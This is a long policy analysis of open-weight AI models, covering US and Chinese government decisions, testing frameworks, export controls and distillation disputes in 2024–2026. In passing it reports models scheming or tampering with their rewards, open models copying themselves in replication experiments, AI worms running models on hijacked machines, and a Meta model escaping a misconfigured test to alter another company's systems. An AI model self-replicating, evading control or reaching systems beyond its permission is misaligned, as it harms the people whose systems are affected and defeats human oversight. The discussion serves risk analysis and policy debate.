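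Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs a system will take basic precautions. An open model may have thousands of operators, and some will take no precautions. Companies might also withhold what they find. Even Anthropic, which probably made the strongest promises, committed only to publishing summaries of its tests for released models. Researchers also disagree about what would count as a serious warning. When studies in 2024 found that models would sometimes scheme or tamper with their own rewards, researchers argued about whether the results mattered, and senior politicians mostly ignored them.

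Even a clear warning might not be enough. If every company but one stopped publishing model weights, the public would still have a dangerous model, so any restriction would have to be global. Governments would have to agree on it within the lag between closed and open models, which is probably less than a year. They would then have to enforce it against people who can copy a file, and decades of laws against film piracy have not stopped it. Searching private computers for model weights would require surveillance that few countries would accept.

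A ban on models that can already replicate might also come too late. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nobody could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model. By February 2025 a developer could do so with about 1,000 training examples. Z.ai likewise built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A model that fails every replication test at release might pass a year later, once people have better training methods and software.

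Governments have done more since this argument first appeared, but they have mostly added tests. For example, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its release, but Moonshot still published the weights. In September, the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi urged Communist Party officials to keep humans involved whenever AI improves itself. (The section on Chinese decisions covers Xi Jinping's remarks on loss of control.) Neither testing nor human involvement in self-improvement provides a way to stop copies that are already running.

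### Computing power, early warning and outside research

Computing power is a real obstacle for rogue copies of the largest models. Renting enough chips to run one copy of Kimi K3 costs about $1,700 a day, as explained earlier, so a rogue copy would have to earn or steal that much every day. A thousand copies would need $1.7 million a day. Cloud companies would cut off a customer that stopped paying, and the owner of a stolen server would probably notice the extra load.

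Small models avoid much of this. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describes a self-spreading program that runs open-weight models on the machines it takes over, so its creator does not pay for the computing power. Air and colleagues found that each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder. For now, the strongest models are too large to hide easily, and those that could spread cheaply are probably too weak to survive a determined effort to remove them, though this protection will diminish as small models improve.

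Stronger closed models will probably reach both capability lines first, which should also give some warning. The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in hacking is a rough guide to how long that warning would be. Developers that keep control of their own models could use them to find and shut down rogue copies of weaker ones.

But the warning is useful only if somebody gives it. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in at the company before OpenAI published its own account. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic let METR study its internal data for about 11 weeks, but that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about the acceleration. Chinese companies must report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so a government might learn of an escape and act on it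 while everyone else running the same open model knew nothing.

The best argument for continuing to publish weights, at least for some models, is that they help outsiders study how to keep AI under control. With the weights, researchers can retrain a model however they like, study how it behaves without its refusals, and examine its internal calculations. Closed services allow little of this. For example, Air and colleagues could observe Qwen models copying themselves, but without the weights for Claude and GPT, they could only observe those models copying something else.

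The critic of Greenblatt who doubted that this work needs the largest models found that researchers mostly used an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 and another model with 32 billion parameters. Others pointed out that researchers also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and expected researchers to move to somewhat larger models. The largest open model in the replication experiment had 122 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 23 times that size. But publishing only smaller models would not remove the risk of replication, because of the open models Air and colleagues tested, the smallest, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself most often.

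## Decisions by the US government and American companies

No federal rule requires an American company to test a model before publishing its weights, and the voluntary testing scheme that the White House completed in August 2026 excludes open models. Policymakers in Washington have argued much more about whether American businesses should use Chinese models. That question is mostly separate from the danger of open weights, because a criminal gang can still download GLM-5.3 after an American bank stops using it.

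### Federal policy before 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the Biden administration's review of open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was reasonable at the time, because the best open model that month was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. CAISI tested Kimi K3 on flaws in Chrome two years later.

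Some members of Congress wanted to act sooner. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* describes the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill was necessary to keep American AI out of China's hands, but it did not become law.

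In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of advanced chips and of some closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, it left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that American open models could become a global standard, which would give them strategic value.

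### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos Preview alarmed officials about hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

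Ten days later, the Commerce Department instead imposed a licence requirement under export law. Its directive of 12 June covered Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The models stayed on Anthropic's computers, so a foreign person's use of them counted as the export. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide.

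The shutdown was temporary, and by the start of September Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1. But the Commerce Department had made two closed models unavailable to everyone with one letter. It could not do the same with published weights, such as those of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released 45 days after the letter.

### The debate over banning Chinese models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, and within days the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Axios reported that some officials had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*.

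On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using banned Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government might impose sanctions or add Moonshot to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

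Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered a milder option, which was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The NSA and the White House cyber office also considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that 179 startups immediately objected in a letter to the administration on 22 July, saying a ban would be "a tax on intelligence". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop."

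Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, gave a security argument against a ban, noting that Hugging Face had just needed a Chinese model to investigate a break-in at the company. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, published an argument against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It favored gathering evidence on those risks while acting directly against the companies that build the models.

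The administration did not impose a general ban. By early August, it had told companies that its testing framework would not restrict open models after their release.

### The July letter on open weights

The companies opposed to a ban made their fullest case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026 that Microsoft published. By August, roughly 270 organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

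Much of the letter is about competition. A hospital that can download a good model can choose who hosts it, adapt it to its own records and keep the adapted version if the supplier raises prices. Developers then compete with one another, and cloud companies and chipmakers compete to run the model.

The letter also argues that relying on a few closed models concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The June shutdown is good evidence for this, although the letter does not mention it. Every business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Businesses running their own copies of GLM-5.2 did not face this risk. Running a model this way protects users such as hospitals from a shutdown, but it also means that nobody can switch off a gang's copy.

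On safety, the letter acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but says openness should help more people find and fix problems, as it has with open-source software. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can read trillions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a mistake. As explained earlier, a corrected model also does not replace the copies an attacker already has.

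The signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the government to address unlawful copying with targeted legal and commercial measures, without restricting distillation in general. As CNAS noticed, the letter never mentions China, which is strange because a proposed ban on Chinese models prompted it.

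### Anthropic's reply

Three days later, Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

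Misuse is Amodei's second worry, and Amodei thinks a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This seems clearly right. Anthropic asks the government for three other things:

- It should stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and other workarounds.
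- It should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- It should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

The letter's signatories and Anthropic agree more than their public argument suggested. Both oppose a blanket ban and want targeted action against unlawful copying. They disagree mainly about testing. A mandatory test could amount to a ban on highly capable open models, depending on what testers assume. If they assume, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that somebody will remove an open model's refusals, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would probably fail. A closed model of equal ability could pass because its filters stay in place. That difference is justified if the filters work, but a company whose business depends on open models has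 good reason to fear the test.

### Commercial interests on each side

Both sides would make money from the policies they recommend. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and investors were examining their finances in July because both companies expected to list their shares within months. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, so anything that slows the Chinese labs helps the American companies keep their customers. Two of Anthropic's three demands would slow the Chinese labs, and the third would also burden Anthropic.

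Uren cites an Axios report in which one source close to the administration claimed that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's denial unless the source meant other companies or the labs' allies.

OpenAI signed the July letter, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. Ball's objection matters for safety as well as profit, because if free copies made frontier training unprofitable, progress would slow for all models, including the open ones that follow.

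The other signatories have their own reasons for signing. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies rent out the machines. DoorDash, which has deployed several families of Chinese models, also signed. So did Mozilla, Hugging Face and Nathan Lambert's Interconnects, which all supplied evidence or arguments used in earlier sections. This is a reason to give more weight to the government testers at AISI and CAISI, though it doesn't make the signatories' arguments wrong.

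### Why the testing framework leaves out open models

The White House finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and has kept the text private. On 4 August, officials went through it with industry staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing several people briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed with three of their own sources that open models are exempt.

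The public executive order does not mention open weights, so officials must have added the exclusion later, when they wrote the framework. They have not given a public reason, but outsiders have offered three main explanations.

The first is lobbying. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which had organised the startups' letter. The timing of Nvidia's contacts with the administration is consistent with this. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the framework meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before.

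Another explanation is that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." But this doesn't explain why the framework also exempts Meta and Amazon, which do care. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests the motive is political and that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than it fears Chinese competition.

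The exemption might not last. Officials told companies at the same meetings that they were considering adding open models, according to the Daily Signal article *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a public-records request for the framework's text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

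MacCarthy thinks the exemption is a mistake and uses Meta as an example. An outside tester misconfigured the environment for a hacking test, and Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, when it was already planning to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. It makes little sense to exempt a model from review because its developer intends to give up control of it.

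American officials test open models despite the exemption. The public has learned a great deal from CAISI's assessments of Kimi K3 and the GLM models, but those assessments gave CAISI no power to delay a release.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". The companies promised internal controls on hacking, biological and chemical threats, a team to check that those controls work, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

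CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, so the accord covers two important open developers that the testing framework exempts. The accord could help during training, when a company can still decide against publishing. But the companies also promised to monitor deployed models, and Meta cannot monitor a copy of Muse Spark Open on somebody else's server. Amazon, which published Ergo at about the same time as the December meeting, is not among the six companies in the accord.

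### The House report on Chinese models

The House committees on homeland security and on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and received classified briefings. The House Homeland Security Committee published their joint report on 20 November. It makes five findings:

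- American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- They choose these models for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply its training data.
- China is deliberately using open release to make other countries dependent on its models. (The next section examines Chinese policy.)
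- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. It also reports that Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". DoorDash treats all model output as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model files, which is sensible with any model, Chinese or American.

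Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about the danger to companies that use these models. The concern that ordinary tests may not detect a hidden flaw applies to every AI system. But in their foreword, the chairmen also raise a more concrete danger, GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which anyone can unlock for a few thousand dollars of computing. They write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. AISI's and CAISI's tests support this, at least for building exploits.

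The twelve recommendations reported in Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* deal better with the first danger than the second. The committees want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop cities and states from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Civilian federal agencies already exclude DeepSeek. These measures could prevent a repeat of the Huawei case, in which Congress had to pay $5 billion to replace the company's cheap telephone equipment and that of another Chinese firm, ZTE. They would not make a power company any safer from a gang with GLM-5.3, but the committees' proposals to share information about threats and strengthen defences might help.

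### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act focuses on promoting American models. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August as H.R. 10152, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), and it passed a House subcommittee five days later. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from using American open models and help remove those obstacles.

*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would also assess models from foreign adversaries and publish its findings. The assessment would cover privacy, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. That could produce useful evidence, but an equally capable American model would deserve the same examination, because a pathogen made with its help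 would be just as dangerous.

Three broader proposals, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

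If the final law covers both open and closed models, approval before release would matter more for open ones, because the regulator would get only one chance to stop an open model. Liability for unintended actions would have less effect, because the developer would probably not be liable if a gang deliberately used a downloaded model to attack a hospital.

### Chip controls

Chip controls are the most direct way for the United States to influence foreign models. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips. As explained earlier, a shortage of computing power is the main reason Chinese models trail American ones.

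The controls have not kept all restricted chips from Chinese companies, however. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that officials have also examined whether firms exploited a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. In May the government reaffirmed that nobody may sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, to Chinese companies.

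Huang disputed the accusation against Moonshot, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). But he testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

Even perfect enforcement of the controls would affect only future models. It would not remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer or stop somebody with a modest number of chips from training it further. The controls delay future models, which is valuable if hospitals and power companies use the time to repair their systems.

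### Action against distillation

Companies can detect and block accounts that copy their models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to help each other do so. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would add government penalties. Officials would identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly extract results from American models, then consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List. The House China committee also wanted to refer cases to the Justice Department.

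Penalties come after the copying, and the copiers use proxy networks and false accounts. It is also unclear how much being on the Entity List hurts a company that gives its product away. Z.ai, which the House report calls by its older name, Zhipu, is already on the list, but it still built GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face could still run GLM-5.2. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology, but doesn't by itself stop Americans from using weights that are already public.

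Stopping distillation entirely would probably lengthen the lag by months, as discussed earlier. Even OpenAI's Ball does not think distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

### Limits on use inside the United States

A ban on use works best on organisations that obey the law and keep records. The government can tell a federal contractor not to use Qwen and check whether it complied. Enforcement is harder when someone has fine-tuned and renamed the model. Cursor, an American company, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, which is Chinese. If a ban on Chinese models covered Cursor's model, thousands of programmers might be breaking the rule without knowing it.

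MacCarthy thinks the government could also keep dangerous open models away from many criminals. Criminals have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or rent servers from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to American law. A ban would not be perfect, but neither are bans on guns or child sexual abuse material. Truth on the Market, which opposes most restrictions, also says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

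This approach would work better for Kimi K3, which most people can run only on rented servers, than for a model that fits on a laptop. People can download models from ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, or rent servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that foreign providers are the real gap in this approach and wants China to help close it.

A host that blocks a model also prevents defenders from using it there. In Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the publication's technology editor says governments "can’t stop software at the border" and should harden their own defences.

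### Testing and export controls on weights

Testing can keep a dangerous open model from the public only if it happens before publication and someone can act on the result. The American framework meets neither condition for open models. MacCarthy proposes testing every model, open or closed, and making passing a condition of access to the American market. That would give Chinese companies with American customers a reason to cooperate. A company that publishes weights for prestige would have much less reason, because its weights would spread even if it couldn't sell to Americans.

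Some critics think testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for example through fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. A better answer is to test the model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did.

Export controls have the same timing problem. Khawam argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. For an American model, the obvious chokepoint is the developer's servers before release. If Commerce could require a licence before foreigners used Fable 5, it could presumably try to require one before a company posted weights that any foreigner could download.

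Just Security warns that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse by Americans. The controls would also not cover the best open models. A licence rule could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but not Moonshot from publishing the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so for now restricting American weights would take very little away from attackers. Just Security has also argued that ending American open releases would lead more of the world to use Chinese models.

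### American open models as a strategy

American companies have returned to open weights for different reasons, which are easier to understand next to what each company sells.

| Company | On the August list of signatories | Main open-weight release | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Ergo, about December 2026 | Online retail and cloud computing |
| Meta | Yes | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Advertising |
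| Nvidia | Yes | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | AI chips |
| OpenAI | Yes | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Access to closed models |
| Thinking Machines | No | Inkling, 2026 | Tools for customising models |
| Anthropic | No | None | Access to closed models |

Free models benefit Amazon and Nvidia, because customers still pay for the computers that run them. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away. OpenAI has more to lose, and its open release was much weaker than the models it sold. Thinking Machines sells tools for adapting models, and those tools are more useful when people can obtain the weights. It has also proposed the staged access described earlier, which is the most cautious route to release.

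Several groups now want the government to make developing American open models a national strategy. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants safer American open models made a national priority and warns that the United States will otherwise leave open AI to China. The House committees also put building an American alternative first among their groups of recommendations, and Uren thinks it is their best idea.

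The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading labs the protection from antitrust law that they want, so that they can cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. In return, the labs would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now irregular. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

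It might also get narrower. An American open model that only matches Kimi K3.1 Pro adds little risk. But to win customers back and keep them, American companies would have to stay ahead of the Chinese labs, and each release that advanced the open frontier would give attackers new capabilities. The Chinese models would also remain in circulation. The Manhattan Institute's evaluation is therefore essential to its plan, but the government's current framework would exempt these American models from review.

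## Decisions by the Chinese government and companies

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more influence than the US government over which models people can download next year. So far it has let companies publish their models. In October 2026 it proposed export licences for the largest and most capable models, but promised to grant them automatically for open releases. Several companies have started to weaken their models' hacking abilities before release or to withhold the weights. Some seem worried about misuse, and others probably just want to sell access.

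### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Chinese start-ups usually have too few chips and not many customers abroad, and publishing weights helps with both problems. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the chip shortage makes it hard for these companies to serve users while training their next models. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve users on their own chips. Moonshot gives up only some of its revenue this way, because the licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to sign a commercial agreement. Alibaba has copied the idea and now seeks a share of what outside hosts earn from Qwen3.8.

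Releasing a good open model also attracts investors and staff, as other start-ups learned when R1 made DeepSeek suddenly famous. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, publishing weights and designs has also helped Chinese companies win trust. For example, a foreign hospital that would never send patient records to servers in China can run Qwen on its own servers.

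Alibaba is in a different position because its huge cloud business gives it more chips to serve users, and it wants those users as cloud customers. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its paid service, which Webster thinks was probably for business reasons. It went back to publishing its top model with Qwen3.8. A start-up might also stop publishing once it has enough chips to serve customers itself.

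### Why Beijing has allowed it

The Chinese government could stop these releases by law or by less formal means. Webster infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. This inference is probably right, though it assumes that officials knew what the models could do. American and British testers published preliminary results on K3 only four days before Moonshot released the weights.

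Beijing benefits substantially from open models, despite the risk. In March, Rakuten launched Japan's largest model, partly with government money, and its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Qwen. People who build on Chinese models may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies. Cheap open models also undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, which Beijing may welcome after years of American chip controls.

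Open models are also part of Chinese diplomacy. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be headquartered in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire points out that an institution able to spread Chinese models abroad could also ration them.

### Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026

The next day Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in the same city and urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Some listeners took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its best models whatever the risk.

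But Xi also said that AI must be secure and controllable. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* reports that he wanted AI to stay under human control and wanted countries to set up early warning and emergency response systems. He called for better measures against loss of control as the technology advances. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Webster cites, notes that "control" here means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue. It presumably includes the state's control over the technology.

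Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Chinese leaders have said for years that development and security depend on each other, and one of the country's main AI regulations requires the state to give them equal emphasis. Even the phrase "open source and openness" appeared in a national AI plan in 2017, before today's chatbots existed. The speech is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would do if a Chinese company were about to publish a model that could help cause a pandemic.

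### Dangers that might change the policy

Webster considers it unlikely that the Communist Party will close open models out of fear that dissidents will use them, though people often expect this. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to pass several identity checks on platforms that the state monitors, and a language model does not help them avoid the checks or the monitoring. The models have also been trained to observe some political discipline.

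Cyberattacks on Chinese systems seem a more plausible trigger, but China was already very exposed to American spying and sabotage. A better open model would change its situation only if some attacker had the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacked only the model. A disaster abroad might also damage China's reputation if investigators traced it to a Chinese model, which Webster compares with the recriminations over COVID-19.

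Webster wrote this on 17 August and asked whether officials would accept the spread of a model as capable as Mythos. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 later that month was a partial test, because the model was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Beijing let the release go ahead. The export rules followed about seven weeks later, but officials had been working on them since the first half of the year, so GLM-5.3 cannot be the whole reason for them.

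A demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might alarm leaders more. Even then, Webster thinks they might settle for milder measures, such as filtering the training data or strengthening refusals. Filtering would reduce the risk from an open model more than strengthening refusals would.

Officials may also believe they have time. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans will probably run into any extraordinary danger first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This plan depends on Chinese models being far enough behind American ones, and on American companies reporting what they find. If the lag is as short as Kimi K3.1 Pro's, a ministry would have about two months to hear about a danger, agree on a response and send it to every company.

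### The draft export rules of October 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) talked to companies about limiting advanced AI models months before it proposed anything. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, an issue of Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, discusses a July Reuters report about meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The meetings covered limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed, which might apply only to future models.

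On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry published Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. MOFCOM has updated this catalogue since 2001 and in recent years has mostly added technologies in fields where China dominates production, such as rare earths and battery materials. Twenty-three of the proposed additions concern AI. Companies could not export six of these at all and would need a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

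The most important item for open weights covers the core technology of large models, which includes the weights, the source code and methods for training and running the model efficiently. A company would need a licence to export this technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

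ChinaTalk applied the operations and parameter tests to Chinese models using Epoch AI's estimates. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the limit of 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that, 2 × 10²⁵. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters, though two of them seem to be the hosted and downloadable versions of Qwen3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale on 23 October, would bring the total to five.

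| Model | Parameters | At least 2 trillion parameters? | At least 10²⁶ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Too new for the October count |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8 (two versions) | 2.4 trillion | Yes | No |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.3 | About 753 billion, if the same as GLM-5.2 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | No | No |

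The operations test catches so little because the largest Chinese models are mixture-of-experts designs with few active parameters. A common rule of thumb for the computing that training takes is:

**training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so a model of that design would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would cover about 32 trillion tokens. By Epoch's rough estimate, even GPT-5 would fall short of the 10²⁶ limit. The parameter test is a better measure of the largest Chinese models, but a lab could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

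The ranking test could apply to almost any successful model. ChinaTalk explains that the draft would count rankings for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, but does not name an organisation to do the ranking. A company might therefore need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world. Kimi K3.1 Pro is thirteenth on Agent Arena, so it would not meet the test there but could on another leaderboard. Seven of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August were Chinese open models, and all seven would meet the test if officials accepted that list.

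None of these criteria measures danger directly. GLM-5.3 is well under both numerical limits, yet it could take full control of a program in an Anthropic test where the much larger Kimi K3 always failed. The rules would cover GLM-5.3 only through a ranking or one of the draft's separate items on hacking.

### Attack tools, pathogens and sensitive data

The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and hiding it from security software. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would apply to technology that meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws would need an export licence if they meet set benchmarks, but would not be banned, presumably because defenders use them too.

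This difference could decide whether a company may publish a dangerous model. A program that keeps rewriting a virus to get past antivirus software clearly falls under the ban. GLM-5.3 is harder to classify, because it finds flaws, builds exploits and also writes ordinary business software. Z.ai could get a licence if officials treated the model as a tool for finding flaws, but could not legally have published it if they treated it as technology for generating malicious code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that the classification may depend on whether a system is mainly meant for sensitive targets, which would let most general-purpose models through.

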